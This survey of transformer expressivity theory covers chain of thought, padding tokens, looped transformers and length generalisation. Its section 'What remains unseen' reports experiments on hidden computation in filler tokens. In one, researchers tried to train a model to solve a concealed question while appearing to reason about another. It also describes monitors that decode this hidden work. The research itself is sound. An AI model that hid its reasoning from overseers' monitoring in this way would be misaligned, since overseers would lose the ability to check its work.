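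With about $n^2$ tokens, a transformer can use ordinary depth-first search to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed graph. Polynomially many tokens let it solve every problem in P, including the grammar problem. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class, but they warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, $n^2$ is 100 million. The constructions also assume that the model gets every token right. If a model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of error on each token and never corrects itself, a chain of 1,000 tokens is free of errors only 37% of the time.

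Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different construction and constant precision. Their transformer evaluates a Boolean circuit one gate per token, so $T$ tokens are enough for any circuit with $T$ gates. The position encodings list each gate's type and the two earlier values it takes as inputs, and attention fetches those values. The position encodings therefore contain the program, and they are different for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers can solve the problems in P/poly, which are those with polynomial-size circuits and no uniformity requirement. This class contains all of P, but also some problems that no program can solve, for the reason Strobl and colleagues gave. The result is therefore best read as showing how much serial work the tokens make possible, while Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is the better guide to what one fixed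 model can do.

### Longer chains decide strictly more

The inequality above leaves a gap between $t(n)$ and $t(n)^2$, so it does not establish whether a slightly longer chain ever helps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, settled this for chains at least as long as the input. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

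provided that $r(n) \ge n$ and that $r$ is easy to compute and grows without sudden jumps, as polynomials do. The transformers have log precision and average hard attention, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, along with position encodings that contain a few numbers computed from the input length. No unproven conjecture is involved. One consequence is that $n^{1.01}$ tokens provably allow these transformers to do more than they can with no chain at all, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

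For Turing machines, the corresponding theorem is from 1965. Its proof builds a machine that simulates every faster machine and then gives the opposite answer. Le and colleagues found this hard to copy, because there is no clean notion of a transformer that takes another transformer as input and runs it. They borrow the Turing machine theorem instead. Translating back and forth gives

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(r^3) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(r^9) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r^9),$$

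so $r^9$ tokens certainly decide more than $r$ tokens. A technique called padding narrows this very wide gap.

Take $r(n) = n$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and suppose for contradiction that $n$ tokens decide everything that $n^2$ tokens do. Pick any problem that a transformer can decide with $n^3$ tokens, and append $m^{1.5}$ stars to each input of length $m$. The padded input has length $N$ of about $m^{1.5}$, so the original $m^3$ tokens are about $N^2$. By the assumption, some transformer solves the padded problem with about $N$ tokens.

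A transformer for the original problem can first write the $m^{1.5}$ stars and then continue as the solver of the padded problem would. It writes a constant multiple of $m^{1.5}$ tokens, which is within the budget of $m^2$. Hence transformers could decide with $n^2$ tokens every problem they can decide with $n^3$, and by the assumption $n$ tokens would also be enough. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the known gap between $n$ and $n^9$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ takes more rounds, with ten being enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

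Most of the paper is devoted to making transformers handle the padding stars. The network for the padded problem must keep later tokens from attending to the stars. It must also copy the vector at the last real input symbol to the end of the padding, so that the first written token is the same as it would be without the stars.

The proof does not produce a natural problem that needs the longer chain. The classes ignore constant factors, so the theorem does not imply that going from 10,000 tokens to 11,000 helps with any particular task. It does show that no fixed power of the input length is enough for everything transformers can do with polynomially long chains. Le and colleagues leave open what happens when the chain is shorter than the input, and whether lengthening the chain by a logarithmic factor adds power.

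### How many tokens a given problem needs

Researchers have proved few lower bounds on the length of reasoning that specific problems require, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes. The most systematic bounds are in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and they hold for unique hard attention.

| Problem | Tokens needed in the worst case | Best known chain |
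|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N$ |
| Product of two $N$-bit numbers | proportional to $N$, even for the middle bit alone | $N \log N$ |
| Median of $N$ numbers | proportional to $N$ | proportional to $N$ |
| Path in a directed graph with $V$ points and $E$ edges | proportional to $E \log V$ | proportional to $E \log V$ |

The parity chain lists the running parity after each bit. For multiplication, the school method takes about $N^2$ tokens, and the shorter chain uses a Fourier transform.

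An attention head reads only one position, but the whole input influences which one, so a single head can check whether all $N$ bits are 1. The parity bound therefore doesn't follow just from the fact that every bit matters. Its proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes a small share of the input so that every vector in the network depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols. With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, fixing up to $c \cdot H \cdot L$ further symbols then determines one written token, so fixing at most $c \cdot H \cdot L \cdot g$ symbols determines a chain of $g$ tokens. If $g$ grows more slowly than $N$, most of the input is still free but can no longer change the answer, which is impossible for parity because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

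By the same argument, a regular language in AC0 needs no chain, while any other regular language needs one whose length is at least proportional to the input's. The swap problem is outside AC0, so writing down the order after every swap is within a constant factor of the shortest possible chain. That factor could be large in a network with many heads and layers. In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on chains that contained only every $k$-th running parity, and the models succeeded up to about $k = 3$.

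These bounds do not carry over directly to softmax attention. Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity with no chain, so the parity bound is false for softmax attention as a claim about whether suitable weights exist. Amiri and colleagues chose their four problems because changing one input symbol often changes the answer, which makes functions hard for transformers to learn without intermediate steps. No one yet knows whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for any of these problems. If none can, training models to reason in ever fewer tokens will eventually stop working on such problems, and the models will need outside tools or a different architecture.

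### Softmax attention and low precision

Multiplying all attention scores by a large constant makes softmax behave almost like hard attention, but this is not enough to carry over the Turing machine simulation to a fixed network. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) explain in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the differences between scores in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shrink as the text gets longer, so the constant would have to keep growing.

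In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) simulate a counter machine, which avoids the need to look up tape positions. A counter machine can only add to a few counters, subtract from them and test whether they are zero, but it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each token records one instruction, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus all the changes recorded in the text. Softmax attention is good at this kind of counting. For parity, the machine starts with the number of 1s and keeps subtracting 2. If there are six, the model writes the subtraction token three times, the counter reaches zero, and the model accepts. If there are five, the counter goes from 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects.

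Counting does not capture the order of symbols, so this method alone cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a relative position encoding, the same one for every Turing machine, which lets the model first convert its input into numbers. A single softmax transformer with fixed weights can then simulate any given Turing machine. However, Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the chain can be exponentially longer than the machine's running time. Softmax therefore does not prevent this simulation in principle, but the theorem does not reproduce the results for linear and polynomial chains.

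Brösamle and Eckstein keep the chain proportional to the running time but let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. At regular intervals, the model writes out the position of the Turing machine's head in binary. Later layers add the movements since then one at a time, and further layers use binary search to find the last write to that position. The underlying design uses only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside its vectors, which makes it robust to rounding. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, but log-precision constructions can break at short contexts even with 32-bit numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction is probably the closest match so far between a simulation theorem and the way people build models, which also get deeper and wider while their precision stays low.

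The paper also covers summarised reasoning, where the model occasionally writes a summary, drops the earlier text and continues from the summary alone. When the model simulates a Turing machine, the summary contains the tape, the state and the head positions. The context length then depends on the machine's memory rather than its running time, and the size of the network depends on the logarithm of that memory. A long search that uses little memory therefore fits into a short context, although the model still writes at least as many tokens in total.

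Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for Sudoku. Without summaries, six-layer models did badly when trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had almost no effect. This fits their theorem better than the log-precision theorems. With summaries, a twelve-layer model trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took between one and nine million tokens.

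Such results depend on the format of the chain. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask which chains a transformer could learn from short examples and then continue correctly at greater lengths. In their idealised model of training, with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, every problem that has such a chain already lies in TC0. The two obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest of several matching entries, which step 2 of the Turing machine simulation requires.

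Kraus and colleagues restore the full simulation by changing what the model writes. Each tape cell gets its own signpost token, so the vocabulary grows with the problem, and the chain records changes of value instead of values. The model can then work out a cell's content by counting how often it changed from one symbol to another, instead of finding the latest entry. With a fixed vocabulary, their theorem implies that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no training length can guarantee correct chains for the swap problem at every greater length. A model may still handle every list it is given in practice correctly.

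## What do steps without readable content add?

A written chain of thought gives a transformer more positions at which to compute and more sequential steps. Padding tokens, which are filler symbols such as dots, add only positions. Because they are fixed in advance, the network can process them all in parallel in one forward pass. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token, which adds sequential steps but no positions. Neither method leaves anything informative in the text, but only looping lengthens the serial computation that a reader cannot see.

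### Padding as workspace

In each layer, attention compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions, but a circuit in TC0 may have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. Padding makes up the difference by adding positions. In the construction described earlier, each padding token stands for one gate or wire of a circuit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) instead starts from a logical formula and uses one token for each way of assigning input positions to the formula's variables.

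A transformer can use $n^3$ padding tokens to check whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three entries that add up to zero. Each token is assigned a triple $(i, j, k)$, looks up those three entries and checks their sum. It then averages the results over all tokens with the same $i$ and $j$, which gives the fraction of values of $k$ that work. If this fraction is above $1/(2n)$, at least one value works. Two more rounds do the same for $j$ and $i$. Attention can also test whether a condition holds for most pairs of positions, and formulas that combine such tests can define every problem in TC0. Fixed networks with log precision, average hard attention and polynomially many padding tokens can therefore recognise every problem in TC0, but none outside it, because padding makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper.

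*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade) proves that constant-precision transformers need padding to solve some problems in AC0. Without padding, such a transformer has an equivalent circuit whose size is at most a fixed power of the input length $n$, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits than that. The proof allows a separate network for each input length. With a uniformity requirement, London and Kanade can separate padded from unpadded transformers only when both have the same depth, and only by using more than polynomially many padding tokens. Nobody has proved that padding is needed at log precision, because the necessary lower bounds for TC0 circuits are missing.

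Padding also cannot replace layers. London and Kanade show that, for any number of layers, padded constant-precision transformers with some larger number of layers can solve strictly more problems. The result follows from a 1986 theorem by Håstad about AC0 circuits, so it doesn't depend on a conjecture.

### Precision and depth matter, attention type and width hardly do

Many results about transformers change with small details of the model. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that polynomial padding removes most of this sensitivity. Padded transformers recognise exactly AC$^0$ with constant precision, and exactly TC$^0$ with precision that grows at least logarithmically. If the network also loops about $(\log n)^d$ times, the classes become AC$^d$ and TC$^d$, which allow circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$ instead of constant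 depth. The only other condition is that width times bits per number must grow at least as fast as $\log n$, since a vector with fewer bits cannot represent $n$ distinct positions.

The type of attention stops mattering because of rounding. In fixed-point arithmetic, a small enough softmax weight rounds to exactly zero. At log precision, multiplying the scores by a large enough factor makes the weight of every position below the top score round to zero, so the two kinds of attention give identical outputs. The factor has to grow with the input length, as in the Turing machine simulation, but Svete and colleagues allow this as long as a simple procedure can compute the network's settings for each length. It is still unknown whether a softmax network with the same settings at all lengths could do as well.

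Width is unimportant because two precise numbers can identify a position. The pair $(\sqrt{1/m}, \sqrt{1-1/m})$ has length 1, and its inner product with another such pair is 1 only if both represent the same position $m$. Extra width doesn't help, since a network with a fixed number of layers still amounts to a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size. But a network with constant precision can't count without limit, even if its width grows polynomially.

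These equivalences assume fixed-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues warn that the upper bounds may not hold for floating-point numbers, which real models commonly use.

### How far loops reach

Suppose a network must decide whether a path leads from one of 1,000 points to another. A padding token for each triple $(i, k, j)$ can check whether the network has already found paths from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. Each loop doubles the maximum length of the paths the network can find, so ten loops are enough.

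The general theorem builds on this example. Path-finding in directed graphs is complete for a class that contains every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, so a padded transformer with about $\log n$ loops can perform any translation between problems that needs only that much memory. It can also evaluate a circuit described in its input, at one level per loop. Every problem in TC$^d$ translates into evaluating such a circuit, which gives the exact match.

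About $\log n$ loops are therefore enough for the swap problem, for evaluating Boolean formulas and for recognising the strings of any fixed context-free grammar. With $(\log n)^d$ loops, where $d$ can be any constant, padded looped transformers reach the class NC, which contains the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time $(\log n)^d$ for some $d$. When the grammar is part of the input, however, recognition is complete for P, so $(\log n)^d$ loops are not enough for any constant $d$ unless P = NC. Most complexity theorists doubt that P = NC, but nobody has ruled it out.

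This ceiling comes from the small number of loops, not from looping itself. For an input of 256,000 tokens, $(\log_2 n)^2$ is only about 320. Since one loop can evaluate one level of a circuit, polynomially many loops would reach all of P, but the model would then lose most of its speed advantage.

| | Padding tokens | Loops with padding | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | positions working in parallel | layers applied in sequence, and positions | forward passes in sequence, and positions |
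| Problems solved at log precision | TC0, with polynomially many tokens | TC$^d$, with about $(\log n)^d$ loops | P, with polynomially many tokens |
| Final order after $n$ swaps | only if TC0 = NC1 | about $\log n$ loops | about $n$ tokens |
| Whether a given grammar generates a given string | only if LOGSPACE = P | only if NC = P, for $(\log n)^d$ loops | polynomially many tokens |
| Longest computation that passes through no token | number of layers | layers times loops | number of layers |
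| Speed | one parallel pass | one loop after another | one token after another |

*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) points to another difference, that chain of thought can use randomness. A model can sample many chains and take the most common answer, while a deterministic loop gives the same result every time.

### Training a model to use dots

Early language models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better after a row of filler dots than when they answered at once. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use such filler.

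Pfau and colleagues' main task was a version of 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 15, 42 and 53 qualify because $1+4+5$ and $5+2+3$ are both 10. They trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples. On lists of 12 entries, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which they describe as near random, even though the model without dots had five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six entries, both versions learned the task.

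This success depended on training data in which half of the examples contained dots and the other half contained a written solution listing the sum of every pair. None of these sums depends on another, so the model can compute one at each dot and, in the next layer, check for a third entry that cancels it. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, the models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

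London and Kanade likewise found that their two-layer networks never beat guessing on parity, at any length, until they received extra training signals. In networks with pause tokens, each pause token was trained to predict whether the string contained at least $j$ 1s, for its own value of $j$, which is the first step of the TC0 circuit for parity. Causally masked networks without pause tokens fell to guessing by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and keeping the mask but adding pause tokens worked better still. London and Kanade attribute part of the gain from pause tokens to the mask, because it lets only the last input position attend to the whole string, whereas every pause token can. However, the masked networks without pause tokens were trained on running parities instead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra positions.

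### Filler in newer models

More recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions for open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller gains for larger models.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models that had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems used two four-digit numbers.

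| Model | Arithmetic: without → with filler | Multiplication: without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but experimenters can't insert the filler themselves through its interface, so selection effects may have inflated the gain. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks even without filler.

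A higher score after filler tokens does not prove that the model used the extra positions to work on the question. In one setting, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped Qwen3-235B even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The filler may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted other tokens' positions.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) give stronger evidence of real computation. They tested the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions with a known intermediate result, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Filler helped most on small systems of equations, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help.

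Brauer and colleagues then translated the vectors at the filler positions into vocabulary tokens. For sums of two facts, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the top layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually present but the total was missing. They also copied the stored keys and values at the dots from one question to another. On questions that add a given number to one fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second, and in 13% of cases the model output it.

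The gain on these equations is consistent with the theory. Solving them takes several dependent steps, but few enough to fit within a network of about 60 layers. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. In an explicit chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler can therefore help with serial problems that already fit within the layers, perhaps by making the computation more reliable, even though it adds no depth.

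### What remains unseen

In a 60-layer model, a chain of computation across the dots can be at most 60 layers long, however many dots there are. Extra dots can let the model compare more candidates at once or retrieve several facts in parallel, but they cannot let it follow an arbitrarily long list of swaps unless TC0 = NC1. Looping the same 60 layers 18 times would give 1,080 layers in sequence without writing any tokens.

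Models can do nontrivial work in one forward pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that models such as GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, correctly answer about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The human time for questions that models answer at this success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019.

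Filler can also help a model meet a second requirement that its text does not mention. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the multiplications it did answer. This condition is very easy to check, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are, and filler did not significantly help with two harder conditions. The instruction was in the prompt, so the experiment tests a capability, not a tendency to pursue secret goals.

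A monitor with access to a model's activations can recover some of this hidden work. Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs neither training nor correct answers. With the help of another language model, it identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of correctly answered questions. Each task had intermediate results that were easy to name, though, and the models had no incentive to hide them.

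The limit on filler applies only when the tokens' content is fixed in advance. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces abstract tokens that serve as a reasoning trace but are not human-readable. If the model chooses each of these tokens based on earlier results, the sequence counts as a chain of thought under the theorems.

Readable reasoning also gives a model extra positions, which it could in principle use for computation unrelated to the words. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this by giving it two questions and rewarding it for solving the second while appearing to reason only about the first. The model earned the reward in other ways. In one version, replacing its entire reasoning about the first question with a single random token did not change its accuracy on the second.

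## Do trained models learn what the theory says they can represent?

Trained models often do not learn functions that they could represent in theory. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on examples, and the resulting weights may work only for inputs like those examples. Transformers often do well on inputs of the lengths in their training data but fail on longer ones, even when some setting of their weights would give correct answers at every length. Success on inputs longer than any in the training data is called length generalisation, and theorists can now partly predict when it happens.

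### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that softmax transformers can represent parity, so a lack of expressivity does not explain why they usually fail to learn it in training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difficulty to parity's high sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length. For 101-bit strings, the average is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

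Highly sensitive functions are hard for a transformer to compute because, as in Hahn's earlier bound, flipping one input bit typically changes the result by only about $1/n$. Layer normalisation can compensate by dividing a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which magnifies small differences when that deviation is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that, as strings get longer, a transformer for parity needs ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification. Slight changes to the weights then disrupt the magnification and make the answer wrong.

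To measure this fragility, write $T_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$, with the two possible answers coded as 1 and −1. The sharpness is the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$L_\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\,\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

In the limit of long strings and then of small $\rho$, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by $n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This ratio of average sensitivity to $n$ is 1 for parity, which equals the change if every answer went from 1 or −1 to an uninformative 0. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem does not predict high sharpness.

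Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower for majority and two other less sensitive functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose steeply just as the error fell to zero. Training can therefore find a solution for parity at a short, fixed length, but a slight deviation from the exact solution causes errors once the strings are long enough.

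Writing out the running parity removes the problem, since each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. This benefit is separate from the extra serial depth that lets transformers with chain of thought solve any problem in P. Parity is already in TC0, so the written steps aren't needed to represent it, but they make it easier to learn.

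The theorem covers only encoders, and it describes the error surface but not how training moves across it. A preference for insensitive functions may be harmless, or even useful, on ordinary data, where changing one word rarely reverses the right answer.

### Shortcuts that work at the training length

For state tracking, training succeeds more often than the parity results might suggest. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 finite-state machines, including ones that track parity and the rearrangement of five objects. Each network received sequences of 100 symbols and had to give the machine's state after every symbol. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy.

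Following 100 rearrangements with so few layers does not conflict with the conjectured limits, because repeatedly merging neighbouring steps in pairs takes only seven rounds. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. When the researchers gave less detailed feedback by hiding many of the intermediate states during training, transformers could fail to find good solutions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored vector, still learned the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that less direct feedback may explain why earlier attempts to train transformers on such languages failed.

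A shortcut can be correct in principle and still fail when training covers only some of the cases it must handle. For parity, the networks appeared to count the 1s and then recall whether that count was even or odd. About 96% of random strings of 100 fair bits have between 40 and 60 ones, so a network trained on such strings sees few examples of other counts. Accuracy dropped when Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s, even at the same length, and the errors were concentrated on counts rare in training. A test on ordinary random strings would not have revealed this weakness.

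Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position encodings during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. When the transformer had to write down each state and its attention was biased towards recent tokens, it learned to update the state one step at a time, as an LSTM does, and remained accurate on longer strings.

### The test on the Chomsky hierarchy

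The largest early test of length generalisation was based on the Chomsky hierarchy, a classification from linguistics that ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape whose length is limited by the input. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from these levels. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs had 41 to 500. The researchers counted a type of model as solving a task if the best model of that type got at least 90% of output symbols right.

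| Type of network | Tasks solved, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 |
| Simple recurrent network | 4 |
| LSTM | 5 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 7 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 11 |

The recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy, but the transformers did not. They scored 52% on parity, a regular task on which guessing gives 50%, yet reached 92% on sorting, which the hierarchy places at the context-sensitive level. The only other task they succeeded at was checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. This pattern held for all five position encodings tested. Delétang and colleagues suspected that longer inputs produced position signals unlike any in training. On one task, the activations for strings of 50 symbols resembled those at the training lengths, while those for 150 symbols looked completely different.

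Delétang and colleagues suggested that their results might imply hard limits on what more data and larger transformers can achieve. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because each network learned a single task from scratch and the transformers in the main comparison answered without writing intermediate steps. The results do show that the Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to what transformers learn, because their success depends less on how much memory a task requires than on whether they can solve it by counting.

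### A counting language that predicts length generalisation

C-RASP is a small programming language built around counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far have some property, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with AND and NOT. For example, let $a$ be an opening bracket and $b$ a closing one. A string is correctly nested if it satisfies

$$\#[a] = \#[b] \quad\text{and}\quad \#\big[\,\#[b] > \#[a]\,\big] = 0.$$

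The first condition requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second counts the positions by which more brackets have closed than opened, and requires that count to be zero. An extended version of C-RASP also lets programs look at nearby positions, such as the previous one, and use repeating patterns, such as every second position.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that can be written as a program in extended C-RASP. For each $n$, the learner considers the transformers that are right on all inputs of length up to $n/2$ and picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. The theorem guarantees that, once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer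 is right on all inputs up to length $n$.

The proof works by elimination. If a program for the task exists, some transformer solves the task at every length with a bounded penalty. Only finitely many algorithms stay within that bound. Each incorrect algorithm fails on some input, and the learner drops it once the training length reaches that input's length. After finitely many steps, only correct algorithms are left.

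Some tasks that transformers can easily represent have no such guarantee. In the networks covered by the theorem, attention can depend on which symbols occur, on nearby positions or on a repeating pattern, so the positions fall into a limited number of groups. If an input of length $2N$ is split in half, processing the second half therefore requires only one total per group from the first half, or about $\log N$ bits in all. Copying an arbitrary string requires all of the roughly $N$ bits in it, so copying is outside the class even though suitable weights for it exist. Adding long numbers is also outside the class.

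Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and chose settings that worked well up to 100, so the real test was lengths 101 to 150. The researchers had found programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. As predicted, copying was easy when no symbol repeated and hard when symbols did.

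One of the four failures was the language of strings over $a$, $b$ and $e$ in which the last symbol other than $e$ is $b$. The difficulty is finding the most recent symbol of a certain kind, which C-RASP cannot do by counting. High sensitivity cannot be the cause, because only the final few symbols matter in a typical string.

The guarantee does not include a usable training length. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise strings with an even number of 1s, up to a maximum of 50, by listing the 26 permitted counts. A learner should therefore eventually generalise, but transformers fail on such tasks in experiments. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines this apparent contradiction and notes that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. For two restricted versions, the paper proves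 that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. The earlier bound was doubly exponential.

The improvement comes from compressing strings, for example by writing a million copies of $a$ as $a^{1{,}000{,}000}$. If two short programs disagree on any string, they disagree on one with a short compressed form, and there are only exponentially many such forms to check.

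Tasks that look alike can need programs of very different sizes. Testing whether a string has more than $k$ 1s takes a program of about $\log k$ symbols, because the program only has to store $k$. The bound on training strings is therefore polynomial in $k$. For parity with at most $k$ 1s, the program's size grows with $k$, so the bound is exponential in $k$. In experiments, Zetzsche and colleagues found almost perfect generalisation on the first task and failure on the second. The exponential bound makes this failure unsurprising, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that so many examples are necessary.

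### Chains of thought on longer inputs

Kraus and colleagues use the same theory to show that, with a fixed vocabulary, chains of thought guaranteed to generalise to greater lengths can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof shows that when a C-RASP program determines each next token, a TC0 circuit can compute the final answer directly, however long the chain is. This result seems to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that polynomially long chains can solve every problem in P.

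The two theorems are compatible because the first shows that suitable weights exist, while the second concerns which chains a learner will reliably extend. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights by hand, and their construction needs more precision as the text grows, so a learner that penalises precision never converges to it. Kraus and colleagues expect their limit to apply also to models with rotary position encodings, which are common in current language models.

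The negative result shows only that, for a problem outside TC0, the learner fails repeatedly on some schedule of training and test lengths. It doesn't rule out success at twice the training length, or limit a model trained at the lengths where people will use it. The remedy described earlier, signpost tokens combined with a record of changes, needs an unlimited supply of labels in theory, but a real model has a fixed context window. Kraus and colleagues calculate that a window of $N$ tokens needs only $N/2$ labels.

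Parity shows how much the format of a chain matters. The usual method goes through the input bit by bit, so the model has to find its place at every step. Kraus and colleagues instead have it write "even, odd, even, odd" and so on until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes four tokens and the last is "odd". At each step, the model only has to check the previous token and compare two counts, both of which extended C-RASP allows.

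Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols, and reported the best three runs for each format. On parity, models using the alternating chain generalised to twice the training length, while those using the ordinary chain failed. On rearrangements of five objects, models using signposts succeeded at up to 1.7 times the training length, and did better still when they also recorded changes. Signposts also helped with Boolean formulas. Adding numbered signposts to the prompts of three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, generally improved their answers without further training. These experiments cover modest lengths, but they suggest that some failures of written reasoning come from the format of the steps rather than their number.

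### Benchmarks with and without written reasoning

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) looked for a serial-depth bottleneck in ordinary benchmarks, using three models and up to 800 questions per benchmark. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens with written reasoning, but had to answer within 32 tokens on most tasks without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning.

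| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
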